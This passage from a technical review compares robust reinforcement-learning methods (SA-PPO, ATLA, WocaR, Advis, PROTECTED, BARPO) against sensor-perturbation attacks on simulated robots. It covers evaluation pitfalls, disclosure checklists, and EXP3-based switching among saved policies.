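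The 20 attackers are a reasonable first screen because an agent that fails against them cannot do better against the full set. Passing is much weaker evidence, since 20 random attackers have a 36% chance of including none from the strongest 5%. Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one method overlapped little with those that worked best against another, so a small set of attackers chosen for one agent could make another look more robust than it is.

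The next table gives their nominal reward, followed by their lowest reward under any attacker. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD. WocaR, which Liang, Sun and colleagues published in 2022, trains an additional network to estimate the policy's worst-case value.

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
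| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Advis keeps the most reward under attack on all three robots, but gives up considerable nominal reward on two of them. Its expected reward is higher than SA-PPO's in Hopper, and higher than PA-ATLA's in Walker2d, only if attackers interfere in more than about 68% of episodes. The selection rule partly explains the lower nominal reward, because once an agent passes the nominal check, its nominal reward no longer affects the choice.

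The figures for the older methods come from new implementations that Andam and colleagues simplified to isolate each method's effect. Their ATLA agent, for example, lacks the memory and the penalty of the strongest ATLA agent from 2021, which scored 1,772 points in Hopper under the attacks of that time. The 869 points in the table are the score of the simpler agent, so they do not correct the earlier result. Coding errors can also affect reported scores. Andam and colleagues found an error in the SGLD search of the original SA-PPO program, which later projects had copied.

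The paper used the same attackers to select the winning settings and to measure the published rewards. With 1,000 episodes for each attacker, chance variation between episodes is a minor concern, but variation between training runs is a larger one. The published ranges allow up to 135 combinations of settings for Advis, before counting the choice of objective and estimator, and up to 72 for SA-PPO. If all the settings were equally good, the best of 72 would exceed the average by about 2.4 standard deviations and the best of 135 by about 2.6. The larger search therefore gives Advis only a small advantage over SA-PPO, but the published rewards for both methods may be too high. Each method used three training seeds, and the paper does not explain how it combined them. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds would better estimate the rewards another user could expect.

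How researchers summarise results over many attackers can change which policy ranks first. Andam and colleagues show that an agent can have the best mean and median reward over 432 PA-AD attackers but fail badly against a few of them. They recommend using the lowest reward, or the average reward against a chosen share of the strongest attackers. In Walker2d, Advis beats SA-PPO when the average covers the strongest 2% or fewer, which is about 47 attackers, and SA-PPO wins when it covers more. As with the attack suite, the lowest reward is the safer basis for choosing a policy. Whichever summary researchers use, they should choose it before seeing the results.

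Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean of episode rewards, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters and so can hide failures. If a policy earns 4,000 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its ordinary average is 3,200, but its interquartile mean is 4,000, the same as if it never failed. Someone choosing a policy for deployment should also look at the ordinary average and how often the policy fails.

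Testing the six methods this way took about 8,292 processor-hours for each robot, not counting the search for good training settings. A smaller search over attack settings can still help. In random searches of up to 56 settings for the robust Sarsa attack against PA-ATLA agents, larger searches came closer to the strongest attack, though none beat the full grid search.

### What to disclose

A report on a robust policy should give:

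- **Training:** the number of runs and settings tried for each method, including failed runs, and the results of every run with the chosen settings.
- **Checkpoint:** whether the network is the last or the best from its run, and how many checkpoints were in the comparison.
- **Selection rule:** the exact score or floors, with the weights and attack sizes, and whether the authors fixed them in advance.
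- **Status of each figure:** whether it belongs to the best run, the median run or an average over runs, and which quantity determined the order.
- **Attacks:** the attack suite and its settings, including the number of learned attackers trained against each policy, and which attacks played no part in selection.
- **Final test:** nominal reward and attacked reward at each size on fresh episodes, with the number of episodes, the type of average and the standard errors.
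- **Software:** the versions of the code and simulator, and any changes to the methods used for comparison.

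## Keeping several policies and choosing during use

A developer who deploys a single policy has to predict the attacks it will meet. The alternative is to deploy several policies and choose among them by the reward they earn. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, PROTECTED, which trains a small set of policies in advance, draws one at random at the start of each episode, and gradually favours those that have earned the most reward.

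### Regret against the attacker actually faced

Most robust training methods seek the policy with the highest reward under the strongest attacker. Liu and colleagues object that this attacker may never appear, because the strongest attack is hard to learn and protected sensors may limit real attackers to occasional or weak interference. If it never appears, a policy built for the worst case gives up nominal reward without any benefit.

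They therefore judge a defender by its regret:

regret = total reward of the best single policy against the attacks that occurred − total reward the defender earned

Of the two BankHeist policies from the example of continued training, the earlier one earns 213 more points per episode under attacks of size 10/255, and the later one earns 733 more under attacks of size 15/255. If a defender has only these two policies and every attack in 100 episodes has size 10/255, always using the later policy gives a regret of 21,300 points. If every attack has size 15/255, always using the earlier policy gives a regret of 73,300. Switching to the better policy after ten episodes would reduce either regret by 90%.

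If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average regret per episode approaches zero. The defender then does almost as well as someone who knew the attacks in advance and picked the best single policy for them.

### Why the set must be small

Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always achieve this in a practical number of episodes if the comparison includes every possible policy. Their example works like a combination lock. At each step, one of two actions keeps the agent in a good state, and the other puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent earns 1 if it ends in the good state and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, it sees each mistake immediately and can learn the sequence step by step. The attacker shows it the same observation at every step, so it learns only at the end whether the sequence was right. With 20 steps, there are more than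 a million sequences to try.

The example is extreme because the attacker hides the state completely and the defender does not already know the right actions. A developer who has trained in the same environment would usually know more. Liu and colleagues add that the result may not apply if alterations are small and similar states have similar rewards and consequences, but leave the question open.

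The problem becomes manageable if the defender competes only with the best of K saved policies. It is then a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them. For an algorithm called EXP3, the expected regret satisfies

average regret per episode ≤ 2H · √(K ln K / T)

where T is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. The reward per step is at most 1, so H is also the highest possible total. With five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is 20% of H. Reducing it to 1% would take about 320,000 episodes, although learning can be much faster than this guarantee.

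The saved policies may all be poor against some attacker. Liu and colleagues define the gap of a set as the most that its best policy falls short of the best possible policy against any attacker. Adding the gap to the bound above gives a bound on regret against all policies. A larger set may have a smaller gap, but the defender needs more episodes to learn which policy to use.

### How the choice changes after each episode

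EXP3 keeps a running total for each policy. After each episode, it divides the reward by the probability that the policy it drew had of being drawn, and adds the result to that policy's total. The division compensates for some policies being drawn less often. The probability of drawing a policy in the next episode is proportional to exp(η · total), where η controls how quickly the choice shifts.

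Suppose policy A earns 0.9 without an attack and 0.2 under attack, while policy B earns 0.7 in both cases. With η = 0.5 and an attacker present throughout, three episodes might go as follows:

| Episode | Chance of A / B | Policy drawn | Reward | Added to its total | New chance of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 55% / 45% |
| 2 | 55% / 45% | B | 0.7 | 1.6 | 36% / 64% |
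| 3 | 36% / 64% | B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 25% / 75% |

Policy A becomes more likely to be drawn even after a poor result in the first episode, because any positive reward raises a policy's total. B overtakes A because B's total grows by 0.7 per episode on average, compared with 0.2 for A.

EXP3 can be slow to respond if the attacker leaves. After 100 attacked episodes, B's total is ahead by 50 on average. A then gains only 0.2 on B per undisturbed episode, so it needs about 250 of them to catch up. Catching up may take much longer, because the defender rarely draws A and so has few chances to learn that A now does better. A smaller η keeps A in use for longer, but also delays the original shift to B.

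### Finding the set one policy at a time

Liu and colleagues define a non-dominated policy more strictly than the definition used so far. They count a policy as dominated if some random mix of the others earns at least as much against every attacker. On the published averages, this would exclude the Hopper agent that no weight could select. They call a set optimal if its gap is zero and look for the smallest such set.

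Their procedure starts with the policy that earns the highest reward against any attacker, typically one that does very well undisturbed. It then repeatedly adds the policy with the largest advantage over the best mix of those already in the set. Suppose there are four possible policies, and the attacker is either absent or present:

| Policy | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
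| Q | 4 | 8 |
| R | 8 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 5 |

P comes first because its nominal reward of 10 is the highest reward in the table. Q comes next because it beats P by 6 points under attack, more than R or S does. An even mix of P and Q averages 7 points without attacks and 5 under attack. R beats that mix by one point in both conditions, so it belongs in the set too, while S adds nothing to the set. R is useful when attackers interfere in half of the episodes, because it then averages 7 points while P and Q each average 6.

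In theory, this procedure reaches any chosen positive gap after finitely many policies. If each step has a unique best choice and a gap of zero is attainable, it needs at most one more policy than the smallest optimal set. But that smallest set can be very large. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and H steps in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least a quarter of a point. With ten steps, getting below that gap requires at least 1,024 policies, though a quarter of a point is only 2.5% of the highest possible reward.

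In practice, PROTECTED trains each new policy together with an attacker. The attacker looks for alterations under which the new policy most outperforms the best existing one, and the policy learns to earn more reward under those alterations. Training therefore focuses on attacks that the existing policies handle badly but a new policy could handle well. The theorems assume exact solutions, so they do not guarantee that a trained set is optimal or minimal.

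The first policy trains for 5 million steps in Ant and 2.5 million on the other robots. Each later policy starts from the previous one and trains for half as many steps as the first, so five policies take three times as many steps as the first alone. Liu and colleagues estimate the running time at about twice that of PA-ATLA or WocaR.

### Results on four simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested sets of five policies on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant in the MuJoCo simulator. They compared PROTECTED with ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR under random noise, robust Sarsa and two kinds of learned attacker. For the learned attacks, they trained 108 attackers and reported results for the strongest. They also let EXP3 choose among the three older agents, which helps separate the benefit of switching from that of the new training method. The table gives nominal reward and then the lowest reward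 under any of the four attacks.

| Robot | WocaR alone | EXP3 with the three older agents | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,624 / 2,442 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest figures throughout. Its lead under attack is large in Walker2d and Ant, but in Hopper and HalfCheetah it leads WocaR by only about 1.4 standard errors. WocaR also does better against one of the learned attackers in HalfCheetah, scoring 5,365 to PROTECTED's 5,089.

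Most of the improvement comes from training the policies rather than switching between them. In Ant, letting EXP3 choose among the older agents raises reward under attack by 82 points over WocaR alone, and PROTECTED adds another 1,066. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier methods often get stuck at a poor local optimum, and that making each new policy behave differently from the last helps avoid this.

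Their repeated runs support this explanation. The figures for PROTECTED are medians of 21 repeats, and its best repeats are not always better than WocaR's. Under PA-AD, the best WocaR agent scores 3,284 in Hopper and 4,579 in HalfCheetah, while the best PROTECTED set scores 3,057 and 4,533. A developer who can train many WocaR agents and keep the best may therefore do as well on these robots without switching. In Walker2d, the best PROTECTED set is far ahead, with 6,052 compared with 4,239. (The appendix also gives lower medians for PROTECTED in Walker2d and Ant than the main table does. They match WocaR's best results exactly, including the standard deviations, so they are probably copying errors.)

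The experiments do not test the best single policy from PROTECTED's set on its own. In Walker2d, reward falls by only 8% under attack, so one policy might do well both with and without attacks. If so, a developer could deploy that policy alone and keep most of the benefit.

A small set of policies seems to be enough. Liu and colleagues report that increasing the set from three policies to seven raised the reward under PA-AD by 235 points in Hopper, 147 in Walker2d, 46 in HalfCheetah and 35 in Ant. With 50 episodes per figure, chance could explain any of these increases.

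### Time to adapt and attackers that change

After every episode, EXP3 needs a reward that the attacker cannot falsify. A simulator calculates reward from the true state, but a deployed robot may have to estimate it from the same sensors that the attacker alters. Adaptation requires little computation because it changes only the probabilities of choosing each policy, not the networks.

In the published adaptation plots, the defender identifies the best policy within 800 episodes. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) reports an independent test in which fewer episodes were enough in most environments. PROTECTED performed poorly with no adaptation and was more uniformly robust after ten episodes. EXP3 starts by giving every policy the same probability, so the test without adaptation measures a policy chosen at random from the set rather than the best one.

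To test PROTECTED against changing attacks, Liu and colleagues turned PA-AD on and off in Ant, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than WocaR and PA-ATLA on every schedule, and its probabilities of choosing each policy shifted as the attacks started and stopped. But PROTECTED also beats both methods in Ant with PA-AD and without it, so its higher average is weak evidence that it adapts quickly. The schedules also didn't depend on the defender's choices.

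A smarter attacker could wait until the defender favours a fragile policy before attacking. Ordinary regret does not fully account for this, because it treats the attacks as fixed, even though a different policy might have provoked different attacks. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies policy regret, which compares the defender's reward with what a fixed policy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. In one experiment, a learner chooses among six fixed rules for classifying handwritten digits, while an opponent changes the mix of digits in response to the learner's recent choices. Nobody appears to have tested PROTECTED against such an opponent.

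Another remedy for changing attacks is to discount old results. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) does this for simulated drones that must avoid moving obstacles. The method keeps a probability distribution for each policy's chance of success, draws a value from each distribution, and uses the policy with the highest draw. At every update, it multiplies old evidence by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, evidence from 50 updates ago has about 8% of its original weight. The bound on regret still grows with the square root of the number of changes in the attack, so four times as many changes double the bound.

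Panda and Guo judge a policy by how far an attack shifts its value estimates, so the method doesn't have to wait for a whole episode's reward. They report shorter flight paths and fewer conflicts than with robust methods that do not adapt. Calculating the shift requires the unaltered observation, which their program has because it creates the attack itself. A deployed drone under attack does not have that observation.

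### When a single policy is the better choice

Switching between policies helps only if conditions last long enough. Suppose the defender is using policy A from the earlier example when an attack begins, and keeps using it for 20 episodes. The defender then loses 20 × 0.5 = 10 points compared with always using B. A scores only 0.2 points more than B in each undisturbed episode, so making up the loss takes 50 such episodes. If attacks are separated by fewer than 50 undisturbed episodes, always using B is better.

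A single policy also makes sense if it does best in every condition the developer expects. The adaptive training in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* produced an agent that beat its rivals at every attack size tested, so switching to them would gain nothing. BARPO, Li and colleagues' method of weakening the attacker during training, is another option, but their main comparison does not include PROTECTED. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues either, since WocaR scores 1,064 under PA-AD in Walker2d in the BARPO paper and 2,722 in the other. Relative to each paper's own WocaR result, BARPO raises the reward under PA-AD by 154% in Walker2d, 54% in Ant and 27% in HalfCheetah, while PROTECTED raises it by 113%, 36% and 3%. In Hopper, BARPO scores 10% below WocaR and PROTECTED scores 12% above it. These percentages do not establish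 which method is better, because WocaR's lower scores in the BARPO paper leave more room for improvement.

The average over hundreds of episodes is the wrong measure when one failure could destroy the robot or injure someone. EXP3 has to try fragile policies to learn that they are fragile. In such cases, a developer should deploy the most robust policy that meets the nominal requirement and test any others in simulation, where a fall does no damage.
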